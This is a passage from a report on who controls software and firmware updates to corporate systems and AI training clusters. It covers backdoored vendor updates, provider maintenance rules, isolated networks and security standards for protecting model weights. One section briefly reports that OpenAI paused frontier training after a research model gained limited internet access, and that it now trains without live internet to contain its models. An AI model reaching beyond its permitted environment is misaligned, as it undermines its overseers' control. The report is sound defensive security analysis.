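| AOMEI, April–July 2026 | Up to two months | Not by choosing versions, because it came through in-app promotions | Probably not |
| cPGuard, November 2026 | Less than 12 hours | Not with automatic updates on | Yes, with a day's delay |

### Why testing for crashes is not enough

A backdoor may be harder to notice than an accidental fault, because an attacker who wants to keep using it has good reason to avoid crashing the machine. The SolarWinds backdoor did nothing for its first 12 to 14 days. An update takes 11 days to reach the last of the example firm's five rings, so if the firm had sent the Orion update through them, every machine would have had the backdoor before it became active on the first one.

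A malicious update may be harder to detect in a well-equipped test laboratory than in an ordinary office. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive on machines with certain analysis tools, and the eScan malware did not run part of its attack on machines with certain security products. Firms should therefore monitor test machines from outside, for example at the firewall their traffic passes through.

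Unexpected network connections are a better sign of tampering than crashes. A customer testing the Orion update might have noticed the server contacting an unfamiliar address, but only if the test lasted more than two weeks. Checking for such connections would have missed the M.E.Doc backdoor, which sent stolen data to the vendor's own server inside routine update checks.

Testers can also check whether a security agent still works. After Kaspersky ran the eScan malware on a test machine, eScan could no longer update and displayed an odd error message. A firm that checked only the date of the last update might have missed the problem, because the malware changed that date to look recent.

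### Delay, comparison and public logs

Delaying an update helps if someone else discovers the attack and the vendor withdraws the update before the wait ends. Microsoft's code editor VS Code began waiting two hours before automatically updating its extensions in June 2026, according to SC Media's *Supply chain*. A short wait like this could stop some attacks while barely delaying legitimate updates. Waiting a day would have kept out the eScan and cPGuard updates. A firm would have needed to wait about eight months to avoid the SolarWinds attack.

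Delaying an update works only if the machine checks whether the vendor has withdrawn it before installing. Otherwise, a machine that downloads a bad file immediately and installs it a day later may do so even after the vendor has withdrawn it.

Customers can detect a file meant for one target by comparing the fingerprints of their copies, since even a tiny change to a file changes its fingerprint. If the fingerprint of the example firm's update differs from everyone else's, someone should find out why before installing the update. The comparison takes seconds, but it does not work for files that the vendor legitimately customises for each customer.

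A public release log makes this comparison routine. The vendor publishes the fingerprint of every release in a list that it can add to but cannot secretly change, and customers' machines refuse any file whose fingerprint is not on the list. An attacker who wants one customer's machine to accept a special file must therefore add its fingerprint to the list, where the vendor and outside researchers can see it.

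The log is useful only if someone reads it. The check must run outside the vendor's agent, because whoever controls the agent could turn the check off. The log would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because SolarWinds believed the update was genuine and would have logged it. But it would have given investigators a reliable record of which file each customer should have received.

### Kaspersky replaces itself

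A vendor can also send an unwelcome update without a break-in. In June 2024 the US government banned sales of software from Kaspersky, a Russian security company. The government had long argued that Russia could use Kaspersky's products to obtain secrets and control customers' computers. Kaspersky decided to leave the US market and passed its antivirus customers to the Pango Group, which owns a product called UltraAV.

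On 19 September, Kaspersky's software began deleting itself and installing UltraAV. The change affected nearly a million US machines, according to SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines*. One user wrote that they "nearly had a heart attack" when they found an unfamiliar program. TechRadar's *US Kaspersky customers report replacement antivirus forcibly installed following ban* reported that customers could not accept or decline the replacement, though Kaspersky had supposedly emailed them weeks before. Some who removed UltraAV found it back after a restart, according to *Sudden software change in the USA*.

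The Hacker News (2024) reported that Kaspersky said the update prevented a gap in its customers' protection. This is a decent reason, since many people would have ignored an email and kept an antivirus program that no longer received updates. But Kaspersky could have asked customers first and replaced the program automatically only for those who did not answer.

The Kaspersky episode shows that a vendor can replace its whole product with another company's on customers' machines, and Kaspersky is unlikely to be the only security vendor that can do this. A customer may choose a vendor carefully and still end up with software from a company it has never heard of. The episode is not evidence that Russia ever misused Kaspersky's channel.

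A dishonest employee with access to the release system could do much the same as the cPGuard attacker. Requiring two people to approve each release reduces that risk, but it does not protect against a court or government order that binds the whole company. A public log would help if the order was secret and aimed at one customer, because the special update would either appear in the log or fail the check. The log would not stop a replacement the vendor openly sends to everyone.

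### Refusing updates leaves other doors open

NotPetya supports the argument that firms should fear missing good updates more than receiving malicious ones. It arrived through an M.E.Doc update but could then spread using EternalBlue, an attack tool from the US National Security Agency, as Tom's Hardware's *Backdoored Automatic Updates Amplify NotPetya's Destruction* explains. Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue three months before the attack. A firm that had refused all updates since the start of 2017 would have avoided the M.E.Doc backdoor, but any infected machine that reached its network could have attacked it through that flaw.

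Notepad++ is a smaller example. The hosting provider believes the attackers lost access to its server on 2 September 2025, when it updated the server's kernel and firmware during scheduled maintenance. The attack continued because they had already stolen passwords that worked until December.

Security products and network equipment also have vulnerabilities. In May 2026, the US government added a flaw in Microsoft Defender's engine to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers were already using, according to SANS. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partner agencies urged operators to fully patch Cisco network equipment because attackers were breaking into it.

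Malicious updates are still rare, while attackers use known holes all the time. This is a strong argument against refusing updates permanently, but not against comparing fingerprints, which a firm can do before installing even the most urgent fix.

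## Which parts of an AI cluster does its operator control?

An operator that owns its AI cluster can choose when to change almost every part of it. An operator that rents from a specialist GPU cloud can usually choose when to change the operating system, GPU driver and Kubernetes version, but the provider controls the firmware, network, storage and power. Customers of the large clouds generally have less control, although Google lets some of them postpone maintenance on its AI chips for about 90 days. In all three arrangements, an operator can choose when an update is installed without knowing what is in it.

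### From the power supply to the training program

The bottom layer of a cluster is the building's power and cooling, which have their own control software. If the cooling fails, GPUs slow down to avoid damage. The next layer is the servers, which have firmware in their main boards, management controllers and GPUs. Some servers also contain a data processing unit (DPU), a small separate computer between the server and the network. CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out GPU clusters, uses DPUs for networking, storage and encryption, and to isolate customers from one another.

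The fabric is the fast network that connects GPUs in different servers. GPUs in a training job keep exchanging results, so one bad link can slow them all. A storage system holds the training data and checkpoints.

The operating system and the GPU driver, which lets programs use the GPUs, run on top of the hardware. Kubernetes, or an older scheduler called Slurm, assigns jobs to nodes. A security agent, monitoring programs and an identity service, which checks who may log in, work alongside the jobs. The top layer is the training framework, such as PyTorch, a code library that developers use to build training programs.

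A cluster for inference (running a finished model for users) has the same layers, but it usually runs many independent copies of the model, so it can lose one without stopping the others. By default, Google performs maintenance on a whole group of its TPU chips at once, which suits training because the job stops only once. Customers who serve models on TPU v6e can ask for staggered maintenance instead, so that some copies keep running, according to Google Cloud's *Prepare for maintenance events*.

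### Who decides, layer by layer

Each entry below gives, in order, who chooses when a change happens, how long the operator can delay it, and whether the operator can reverse it. "No limit" means the operator can delay the change for as long as the hardware or software remains usable. "Unknown" means this report has no firm answer, though the provider may have published one.

| Layer | Machines the operator owns | Machines rented from CoreWeave | Google Cloud or AWS |
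|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Operator; no limit; usually | CoreWeave; unknown; no | Provider; unknown; no |
| Network fabric | Operator; no limit; often | CoreWeave; unknown; no | Provider; unknown; no |
| Storage system | Operator; no limit; often | CoreWeave; unknown; no | Provider; unknown; no |
| Server and GPU firmware | Operator; no limit; often | CoreWeave; often until the job ends; no | Provider; about 90 days on some Google machines, none for AWS's live changes; no |
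| Host software under a virtual machine | Operator; no limit; yes | None on bare machines | As for firmware |
| Node operating system | Operator; no limit; yes | Operator; until the version's end of life; yes | Operator, on nodes it manages; until support ends; partly |
| GPU driver | Operator; no limit; yes | Operator; until the version's end of life; yes | Operator, on some services; unknown; unknown |
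| Kubernetes version | Operator; no limit; from a backup | Operator; no published limit; no | Operator until a deadline; about 24 months (Google) or 26 (AWS); for a limited time |
| Security agent | Depends on the agent's vendor | Depends on the agent's vendor | Depends on the agent's vendor |
| Identity service | Operator, if it runs its own; no limit; yes | Unknown | Provider; none; no |
| Monitoring | Operator; no limit; yes | CoreWeave, for the parts it installs; unknown; no | Provider, for built-in parts; unknown; no |
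| Training framework | Operator; no limit; yes | Operator; no limit; yes | Operator; no limit; yes |

The first column assumes that the operator also runs the building. A developer that puts its own servers in someone else's data centre depends on the landlord for power and cooling. It also needs software to maintain the servers, because it can't update thousands of them by hand. NVIDIA documents a controller called NICo that manages servers paired with DPUs and installs services on each DPU. Such a tool does the same job as a cloud provider's maintenance system, but the owner can decide when to use it.

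The second column describes CoreWeave's managed Kubernetes service. According to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, CoreWeave also sells a version with Slurm on top of Kubernetes, and bare machines with no managed scheduler. A customer who chooses bare machines should have the same control over the operating system, driver and Kubernetes as an owner, but still depends on CoreWeave for the building, the network and much of the firmware.

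Many of the unknowns in the third column concern Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Amazon offers it through EC2, its ordinary service for renting machines, so the rules for Amazon's other servers should apply. It is unknown whether Trainium customers get longer notice, as some TPU customers do.

### What a CoreWeave customer can keep unchanged

CoreWeave groups similar nodes into node pools. By default, a new operating system image from CoreWeave waits until the customer approves it for a pool, which CoreWeave calls staging the configuration. Nodes already running keep their old image until the customer reboots them. The customer can therefore reboot two nodes, run a short training job, compare the time per step with earlier runs, and then reboot the rest in small batches. CoreWeave's *Manage Node Pools* says the company keeps up to five earlier configurations for each pool, so the customer can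 also return to one of those.

This is close to ordinary customer staging, but it can go wrong in a few ways. Once a customer approves a new configuration, every replacement node uses it. For example, 64 nodes might be running version 580 of the GPU driver when, on day 30 of a training run, the developer approves version 595, planning to reboot after the run. If a node breaks on day 31, its replacement starts with 595 and joins 63 nodes that still have 580. CoreWeave's *Select GPU driver versions in CKS Node Pools* warns against this mixture because it causes inconsistencies that are hard to diagnose. The developer should try 595 in a separate pool and leave the main pool's configuration unchanged until the run ends.

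Under the default setting, a customer who changes the driver version also accepts any pending CoreWeave updates. Customers choose only the driver's major version, such as 580, and CoreWeave chooses the exact release. To pin a specific release, a customer has to ask CoreWeave's support staff for the name of a suitable image. If the customer specifies no version, the pool uses the newest driver.

Of the other two settings, "Manual" makes every change wait for the customer, and "Always" approves CoreWeave's updates automatically. Under "Always", running nodes keep the old configuration until they reboot, but a replacement node added during a run can arrive with the new one.

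Keeping a driver unchanged for months can also cause problems. CoreWeave says that with some driver versions, training steps on certain machines gradually get slower after days without a restart. It recommends periodic reboots between runs until the customer moves to a driver without the problem, which is difficult if a single run lasts 90 days.

Customers can't keep an old version forever. A July 2026 copy of CoreWeave's guide to its responsibilities says the company moves node pools off end-of-life operating system, kernel and driver versions. The CoreWeave guide of 3 December instead tells customers to ask support when the move will happen and who will do it. Neither guide gives a general notice period.

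Kubernetes versions have a looser limit. According to CoreWeave's *Upgrade Kubernetes*, the customer starts each upgrade and cannot reverse it. Clusters may keep running an old version, with limited support, after CoreWeave stops offering it for new clusters, as it did with 1.33 in May 2026. This gives customers more control than the large clouds' forced upgrades do. But CoreWeave also installs its own networking, storage and monitoring components in the cluster. CoreWeave's *Cluster components* warns that these "change often", and CoreWeave's automation undoes any edits customers make to them.

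### When CoreWeave takes a node away

Customers have much less control over firmware. According to CoreWeave's *Node lifecycle*, the company updates firmware before delivering a node. For customers who don't use its Kubernetes services, CoreWeave also automatically upgrades the BIOS, management controller and GPU firmware at first delivery, but not the firmware of the adapters that connect servers to the InfiniBand fabric.

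After delivering a node, CoreWeave may withdraw it for maintenance, firmware testing or repair. It first cordons the node, which stops Kubernetes from placing new work there. If the withdrawal is planned, CoreWeave normally lets existing jobs finish before replacing the node. The customer can't prevent the withdrawal by lifting the cordon, because CoreWeave's software restores it, according to CoreWeave's *Node cordoning*.

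So a 90-day job could keep a node in place for 90 days, but CoreWeave's *Node state transitions in CKS* lists two exceptions. One is a serious fault, such as a GPU that has dropped off the server's internal connection. If CoreWeave finds one, it starts removing jobs immediately. This is usually harmless, since a job on a broken node is already failing.

The other exception comes from a feature called prefill, which delivers a replacement before the old node leaves, avoiding a gap of 20 to 40 minutes. Prefill has a time limit, 24 hours by default, and when it expires CoreWeave can start emptying the old node even if a job is still running. Since 8 October 2026 prefill has been on by default for new node pools that support it, so a developer who creates one with the default settings may get a day to prepare rather than the rest of the run. The developer can turn prefill off, but a suspect node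 then stays in the job for longer. The largest machines, which CoreWeave supplies by the rack, don't support prefill.

Customers mostly get notices about work on the shared layers. In March 2025, CoreWeave (2025) scheduled five hours of firmware updates on network devices at one site and said that a brief loss of internet access was possible but unlikely. That September, it announced an emergency storage upgrade at another site that could cause a slowdown for about 90 minutes, in a notice preserved by IsDown's *Outage in CoreWeave* (2025). In October 2026, CoreWeave warned in *Planned Maintenance In Progress* (2026) that some equipment might run with less backup power during a 36-hour maintenance window. Customers could prepare for all of these events, but the notices offered no way to choose another date.

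### What OpenAI's contract adds

A large customer can negotiate better terms. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers bare machines. CoreWeave must give OpenAI at least five business days' notice of planned maintenance and 24 hours' notice of critical maintenance. It must also use its best efforts to do the work when OpenAI is less busy.

The contract also bars CoreWeave from changing anything in the "Technical Specifications" without OpenAI's written consent. CoreWeave may still replace parts with equivalent ones, provided this doesn't harm performance, security or availability. If OpenAI refuses consent, the companies must meet within ten days and look for an alternative.

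The scope of this veto depends on the order forms, which define the specifications and are not public. If they list firmware versions, OpenAI can refuse a firmware update, which a renter cannot do in any column of the table. If they list only things like the GPU model and network speed, it probably can't. It is also unclear whether OpenAI must agree to each date for planned maintenance or has already agreed by accepting the general maintenance terms.

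Meta got weaker terms in December 2023. Under CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, CoreWeave can suspend access for emergency maintenance at its sole discretion and can schedule one 48-hour maintenance window each quarter. It has to make reasonable efforts to warn Meta before changing or removing features, but it doesn't need Meta's consent. Planned maintenance could therefore stop a 90-day run at Meta for two days, and could do so twice if the run spanned two quarters.

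These contracts are also useful evidence of where leading developers run their models, although they don't show whether OpenAI and Meta use the machines for training or inference. Lockwood puts the average term of a CoreWeave contract at four years, so both companies probably still had machines there in 2026, and the second column probably applies to part of what they run. Google designs TPUs and has its own data centres, so the first column presumably applies to its own models. The contracts don't cover how other leading developers divide their training, and public information isn't good enough to put each developer in one column.

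A developer can also fit several columns at once. If it copies a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) to a second cluster for inference, the weights' secrecy depends on the less secure cluster.

### TPUs, GPUs and Trainium in the large clouds

Google gives its longest notice to customers who reserve TPUs in All Capacity mode. It announces maintenance about 90 days ahead and performs it at most once every 90 days, according to Google Cloud's *Manage maintenance events with TPUs in All Capacity mode*. The customer can start the work early on one machine, a block of machines or the whole reservation. If the customer does nothing, Google carries out the work after 90 days "without exception".

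Other TPU customers may get much less warning. A September 2025 copy of Google Cloud's *View maintenance notifications* describes seven days' notice for scheduled maintenance and less for critical updates. A developer planning a long run should therefore check its reservation type before relying on the 90 days.

Google also gives 90 days' notice for A4X and A4X Max, two of its GPU machine types. According to Google Cloud's *Manage host events across compute instances*, customers get seven days' notice of emergency maintenance on these machines if they have turned on emergency notifications, but only a few hours' notice otherwise. In either case, the maintenance stops the machine but keeps the data on its local disks.

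This maintenance covers software as well as repairs. The *GCE GPU monitoring guide* on Google's developer forum mentions GPU drivers, the kernels of the physical hosts and management software. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPUs in GKE*, customers of Google's Kubernetes service can turn off automatic driver installation for a node pool and install a driver themselves. But they cannot choose the software underneath their virtual machines.

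Amazon's customers face the live firmware changes, restart deadlines and forced Kubernetes upgrades described earlier. AWS's *Best Practices for Cluster Upgrades* warns that a forced upgrade could disrupt their work.

Amazon controls more of the stack in its managed services. SageMaker, for example, runs customers' models on machines whose GPU drivers Amazon upgrades. A newer driver normally works with older programs. But if the driver is incompatible with the customer's container, the model won't start, according to AWS's *Best practices to minimize interruptions during GPU driver upgrades*.

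### A 90-day training run

A developer starts a 90-day run on 7 December 2026 and plans to finish on 6 March 2027. It uses 64 nodes with eight GPUs each. With hourly checkpoints and a 15-minute restart, as in the earlier Kubernetes example, an interruption sets the run back 45 minutes on average, or 384 GPU-hours.

If the developer owns the machines, it can freeze the firmware, network, storage, operating system and driver on 6 December. New content for a security agent can still arrive unless the developer has paused or pinned it, and any outside service used for logins or monitoring can still change. A repaired server may also come back from its maker with newer firmware, so staff should check its versions before adding it to the job.

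On CoreWeave, the developer can freeze the operating system and driver, but it may lose nodes at short notice. If a node breaks and there is no spare, the developer loses 65 to 85 minutes, including a wait of 20 to 40 minutes for a replacement. A dozen such faults would delay the run by 13 to 17 hours, less than 1% of its length. When CoreWeave gives a day's warning before withdrawing a node, the developer can save a checkpoint first and lose little more than the time needed to restart. Work on power, storage or the network could also slow or stop all 64 nodes at once.

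With TPUs in All Capacity mode, the developer has to plan ahead. If Google announced maintenance on 1 November, it would be due around 30 January, in the middle of the run. The developer should start it early and finish by 6 December, so that Google's next maintenance can come no earlier than about 6 March, the last day of the run. A delay of even a week could push the end of the run into the next maintenance period, and emergency maintenance could come at any time.

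If the developer missed the November notice, the run would still lose little time. Google's sample notification shows a four-hour maintenance window, and Google Cloud's *Perform host maintenance for nodes running training and inference workloads* describes how to stop a training job and update all its nodes together. If the update took the full four hours, the developer would lose less than five hours of a 2,160-hour run.

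The run also needs a stable Kubernetes control plane. Google lets customers block all upgrades for up to 90 days, which would be just long enough for the run. However, an April 2026 copy of Google Cloud's overview of cluster upgrades gives the limit as 30 days, so the developer should check what its own cluster allows.

On Amazon's Trainium, live firmware changes and new control-plane builds could arrive at any time during the 90 days. Most should have no visible effect. A scheduled restart would stop the job, and the developer could postpone the restart past 6 March only if Amazon's deadline for it was later than that.

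The next table shows the harm each kind of change could do. The last column applies if an attacker has tampered with the change or if it contains a serious security mistake.

| Uninvited change | Where it can arrive | Possible harm to the run | Possible harm to the weights' secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on power or cooling | Rented machines and large clouds | Slows or stops every node | None directly |
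| Network or storage update | Rented machines and large clouds | Stalls the job or delays checkpoints | Copies unencrypted data on its way between machines |
| Firmware, DPU or host update | Rented machines and large clouds | Stops the job, or slows one node and so all the others | Reads the weights in memory or as they leave the server |
| Replacement node with different versions | All three | Slow steps or errors that are hard to trace | Little, unless the new version has a security hole |
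| Change to the provider's Kubernetes components | Rented machines and large clouds | Usually none until a node fails | Starts a hostile program on a node that holds the weights |
| Security agent content | All three, if the agent accepts it | Crashes many nodes at once | Lets the agent copy files it can read |
| Change to an outside identity service | All three, if the developer uses one | Blocks logins or checkpoint uploads | Lets the wrong person in |

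The harm to the run is mostly easy to repair. A developer that saves checkpoints can lose a node every week and still finish nearly on time. A bug that silently corrupts the calculations would be worse, because the damage might be in every checkpoint by the time anyone noticed.

No rollback can recover stolen weights. The changes that most threaten secrecy may not interrupt the job, so a developer that judges its provider only by the number of interruptions could miss the more serious risk.

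### Knowing when an update comes and knowing what is in it

A CoreWeave customer that can hold back an operating system image for months may know very little about what the image contains. CoreWeave's example of a waiting update has a three-line summary, which shows the image going from version 2.26.0 to 2.27.0 while the driver and Kubernetes stay the same. Release notes may add more, but the provider writes them. Google's sample maintenance notice for TPUs gives only "PLANNED_UPDATE" as the reason for the work.

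OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave has the same gap. OpenAI may scan CoreWeave's systems and try to break into them, provided it gives CoreWeave the results. But apart from agreed development work, it may not decompile or reverse-engineer them, so it generally can't examine an update's code before accepting it.

The contract partly makes up for this by allowing CoreWeave to look at OpenAI's data only when the law requires it, and by requiring that the statistics CoreWeave collects not reveal that data. These promises are stricter than CoreWeave's general documentation, which allows employees to access customer data for "critical operations". They should discourage misuse by CoreWeave, but they would not stop an attacker who had taken over its update system.

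Owners of machines are better placed, but by less than the first column of the table might suggest. They receive the firmware file, so they can keep a copy, compare its fingerprint with other customers' and test it for as long as they like. But the file is usually compiled code, which is slow and difficult even for experts to analyse, and a test shows only what the firmware did during the test.

Kubernetes is open source, so a Google customer can read the code of a new patch, but may still be unable to refuse it and has limited control over when it is installed.

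Which of the two matters more depends on the danger. Control over timing is usually enough to avoid a crash in the middle of a run, because the developer can wait until the run ends and then try the update on a few nodes. Control over timing does much less to keep the weights secret. SolarWinds' customers chose when to install the backdoored Orion update, and still nobody discovered the backdoor for about eight months.

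## How can an operator get the decision back?

An operator gets the most control by cutting its machines off from vendors' networks and installing every update from a copy it keeps itself. This works best on machines the operator owns, because a cloud provider can still change rented ones from inside its own data centre. The operator must then find, test and install security fixes itself, and quickly. Contracts can cover some of what technology can't, though mainly for very large customers. From December 2027, EU law will let customers opt out of some automatic updates.

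### Settings, dedicated hosts and removing the agent

The easiest step is to use the settings vendors already offer. Setting up CrowdStrike's delays might take the example firm an afternoon, plus someone's time to watch the test machines. The delays would keep many faulty files from reaching the whole firm at once. But CrowdStrike enforces the delays, so they don't protect against an attacker who controls its system.

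A dedicated host costs much more and gives the operator little extra control. On Azure, it lets the operator delay an update for up to 35 days, after which Microsoft installs it.

An operator can also remove the security agent, which stops that vendor's updates and removes a program that can read nearly everything on the machine. But the operator loses the tool most likely to detect an intruder. That may be acceptable on a node that runs one training program and accepts no outside connections, but it would be reckless on office laptops, where people often open email attachments.

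A less drastic choice is to use an agent that takes its detection rules from the operator's own server, so the operator can try each set of rules on a few machines before the rest get it. The rules will be slightly older, and the agent can't check suspicious files with the vendor's cloud. The agent may also contain latent faults, so the operator still has to stage the rules and not just store them.

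### Running the control plane

A firm that installs Kubernetes itself decides when to change both the minor version and the patch. Nobody can force an upgrade on it, so the earlier 120-day run would not have included the two days in which Google could have patched the control plane.

In return, the firm's own staff have to back up the cluster's database, apply security patches and repair the control plane when it fails at night. Once the Kubernetes project stops supporting a version, they must upgrade, buy patches elsewhere or run without them. This is probably not worth it for a firm with one small cluster, but a developer with thousands of GPUs could easily afford a few more engineers.

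A middle option is for the customer to run a vendor's Kubernetes software on its own hardware. Microsoft says that with its version, AKS Arc, users have to act before a cluster gets an operating system patch or a newer Kubernetes version. But they can't alter the components that Microsoft manages, so if one is faulty, they have to wait for Microsoft to fix it.

Neither arrangement affects the firmware below the control plane or the security agent beside it.

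### Bringing updates in through an internal copy

People speak of vendors "pushing" updates, but often the customer's machine opens the connection and downloads the file. A firewall that blocks outgoing connections can therefore stop a pushed update without the vendor's cooperation. The operator then needs another way to bring updates in:

1. One server outside the cluster downloads files from vendors. No machine inside the cluster may contact a vendor.
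2. That server checks each file's signature and compares its fingerprint with the one the vendor has published.
3. Staff install the update on a few canary nodes and run a short job.
4. If the canaries stay healthy, staff copy the update to a server inside the cluster, and the other nodes install it from there, ring by ring.

This is an operator-enforced gate, and it covers content updates as well as programs. The operator can see each update arrive, try it on a few devices first, delay it or refuse it. It can also keep old versions, although a device with an anti-rollback counter may reject them. The July 2024 file would have crashed only the canary devices, but the SolarWinds backdoor would probably have passed all four steps.

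Letting a security agent contact its cloud can undo the arrangement, because the vendor can then send anything the agent will accept. The operator's firewall also needs to cover servers' management controllers, which have their own network connections. On rented machines, the firewall can't stop the provider from installing firmware.

Importing a security vendor's daily stream of content updates by hand is considerable work. An operator could automate the steps and import one batch a day, with a faster route for urgent fixes.

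Isolated networks also tend to reconnect by accident. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, describes automated tests that many classified networks run to check whether they can reach the internet. One expert said that unintended communication on such networks happened about 300 times a year. It isn't clear how many networks that figure covers, but their operators take isolation very seriously. An AI developer should expect the same problem and run the same kind of test.

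The import route can carry attacks too. RAND cites ESET's count of 17 malware families that used USB devices to enter isolated networks over 15 years. Attackers may also break an important service, hoping that staff will connect an outside device to repair it. RAND would forbid such a connection to the most sensitive networks, even during a critical failure. An operator following that rule could not let a vendor's technician log in to repair a bad update.

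### A cloud that runs disconnected

Some vendors sell cloud software that customers run on their own hardware. Microsoft's Azure Local (formerly Azure Stack HCI), for example, can run without a connection to Microsoft's public cloud. Microsoft can't push an update to a disconnected system, but its terms set two deadlines.

Customers can wait up to six months to install updates without losing support, according to Microsoft's *Azure Stack HCI, version 23H2 release information*. That is long enough for a 90-day or 120-day training run.

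The second is harder to ignore. One component, the Arc resource bridge, needs an update within a year to keep its certificates valid, and Microsoft warns that the system's virtual machine functions depend on this. Certificates are digital credentials that parts of a system use to recognise one another. They expire even when the system is offline, so an operator that disconnects can still face an update deadline. These are the general terms for Azure Local, and anyone planning to disconnect would need to ask Microsoft how they apply offline.

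An operator that delays updates may also have to install them in a fixed order. For instance, a customer on one 2023 release had to install an intermediate build before moving to the next release series, so an isolated site would have had to bring in both.

Operators who run the software themselves are still exposed to its latent faults. In 2026, a bug in four monthly releases of Azure Local could delete customers' virtual machines during routine operations. DataON, a hardware supplier, told customers in *Azure Local 2601–2604 potential unintended VM deletion* (2026) to run Microsoft's repair tool immediately rather than wait for the automatic fix. A disconnected operator would have had to learn about the bug some other way and bring in the tool manually. Microsoft also withdrew two of the four releases as update targets (DataON, *Azure Local 2601 and 2602 removed as update targets*). That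 was sensible, but it means Microsoft still chooses which versions an operator can move to.

### Security advice for AI developers

RAND's 2024 report is the usual starting point for protecting model weights. It defines five security levels, each for a more capable attacker than the last, and suggests measures for each level. The deadlines below are RAND's examples.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Suggested rule for updates |
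|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Update office devices within two weeks, or a month if that is difficult or risky |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Install security updates within 7 days on personal devices and 21 days in production, including firmware |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Install critical security updates within 2 days on personal devices and 7 days in production, including firmware |
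| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Run only approved programs |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate the weights' network completely and take software only from in-house developers or extremely reliable sources |

Each level includes the measures of the levels before it, so a developer at SL5 needs an isolated network and must still install critical fixes within about a week.

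A developer that freezes its cluster for a 90-day run would break the seven-day rule if a critical fix came out in the first 83 days. Complying might take little computing time if the developer updates all the nodes together, just after a checkpoint. The greater worry is that a new driver or firmware version might change how the rest of the run behaves, which is a good reason to try the fix on spare nodes first.

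Two other SL3 measures are relevant to pushed updates. One is a "gold image", a read-only reference copy of the software that protects the weights. Staff frequently compare the software in use with it, so they should notice an unapproved change, though only after it has happened. The other bars third-party services from accessing the weights. A security agent with full privileges and a connection to its vendor's cloud is hard to reconcile with that rule, yet RAND's SL1 measures include commercial security software. A developer could satisfy both by keeping such agents on office machines and off the nodes that hold weights.

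In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The following year, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a US national programme to make it possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, then drafted a standard with contributions from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) prohibits all connections between the protected network and outside networks. Everything from outside first enters a physically separate staging area, where automated systems screen it and people review at least a sample of what those systems flag. Machines that hold model weights sit in a further enclosure, the Weight Enclave, which runs only code that staff have tested and signed.

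No vendor could push an update into such a network. The draft is much weaker on checking what an approved update contains. Its screening rules mainly cover material meant to mislead AI models, such as poisoned training data, and its drafters admit that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. AI chips in the enclave would also accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer. That keeps out an intruder's firmware, but it also makes the developer rely on the manufacturer for every new version, including fixes.

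RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a more extreme design for running finished models. Its software is fixed, and data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, separate its parts. Fixing the software avoids nearly all unwanted updates, but it also leaves security holes unpatched. To address this, RAND proposes including very few features and proving mathematically that the critical components work as specified. Slides from the presentation *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (March 2026) list the same choice as "Fixed software, no networking".

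RAND says developers could build such a data centre today with proven technology. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, since the restrictions make it unsuitable for most other uses. The design would be a poor fit for training because researchers constantly change their code.

All of this is advice. The SL5 standard is version 0.1, and its drafters are aiming for 2028 or 2029. The US government has also begun work on the subject, but NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) is a first public draft with basic recommendations.

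### OpenAI's training without live internet access

OpenAI has already adopted part of this approach, though to contain its models rather than to keep vendors out. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company's frontier training now runs with no live internet access. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

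The same barrier may do both. If it covers the nodes and every program on them, a security vendor can't send files directly to the nodes, and OpenAI must bring in updates through its own store or a provider's internal network. OpenAI had also announced in August that it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environments, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That leaves fewer places where one bad update could affect everything.

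But "no live internet access" could also describe a cluster in which only the model's programs are cut off, while security and management software can still reach the internet. If OpenAI rents the machines, the cloud provider might still update their firmware over its internal network, which is not the internet, without breaking the rule. The phrase also covers only training, not the clusters that serve models to users, and it doesn't describe how OpenAI tests an update before letting it in.

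### Official guidance and law

CISA (2024) and its partners released *Safe Software Deployment* on 24 October 2024, three months after the CrowdStrike outage. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) cited the outage when it published the guidance. CISA and its partners ask for customer control over update schedules, and for all code and configuration changes to pass through defined phases of testing and release. Those changes would include a data file like Channel File 291. The guidance is voluntary, so a customer can quote it to a vendor in a negotiation but can't enforce it.

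NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has more force. US federal agencies must choose their controls from it and some contractors must follow it, but it is optional for other firms. NIST (2025) issued Release 5.2.0 on 27 August 2025, in response to an executive order, to make software updates safer and more reliable. The new controls cover logging, finding the root cause of failures and designing systems to withstand them, according to CADE's *NIST updates cybersecurity guidelines to improve software patching and updates*. They are useful after a bad update, but none gives a customer the right to refuse one.

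Thiergart and colleagues also quote parts of the catalogue that help operators more. One control requires organisations to assess a system before they update it. The discussion of purchase contracts mentions requirements for the notice and timing of updates. The control on malware protection calls for automatic updates, but these should follow the organisation's own change-management policy. An agency could therefore adopt a policy of testing new detection rules on a few machines first and still comply.

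The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a binding law that covers hardware and software products sold in the EU and the remote services those products depend on. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties, including those on updates, apply from 11 December 2027.

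The relevant clause, reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions*, requires manufacturers to be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates, which install automatically by default "where applicable". Manufacturers must notify users of available updates, let them postpone updates temporarily and provide "a clear and easy-to-use opt-out mechanism". Their instructions must also explain how to turn off automatic installation, according to *User Control*, an unofficial guide.

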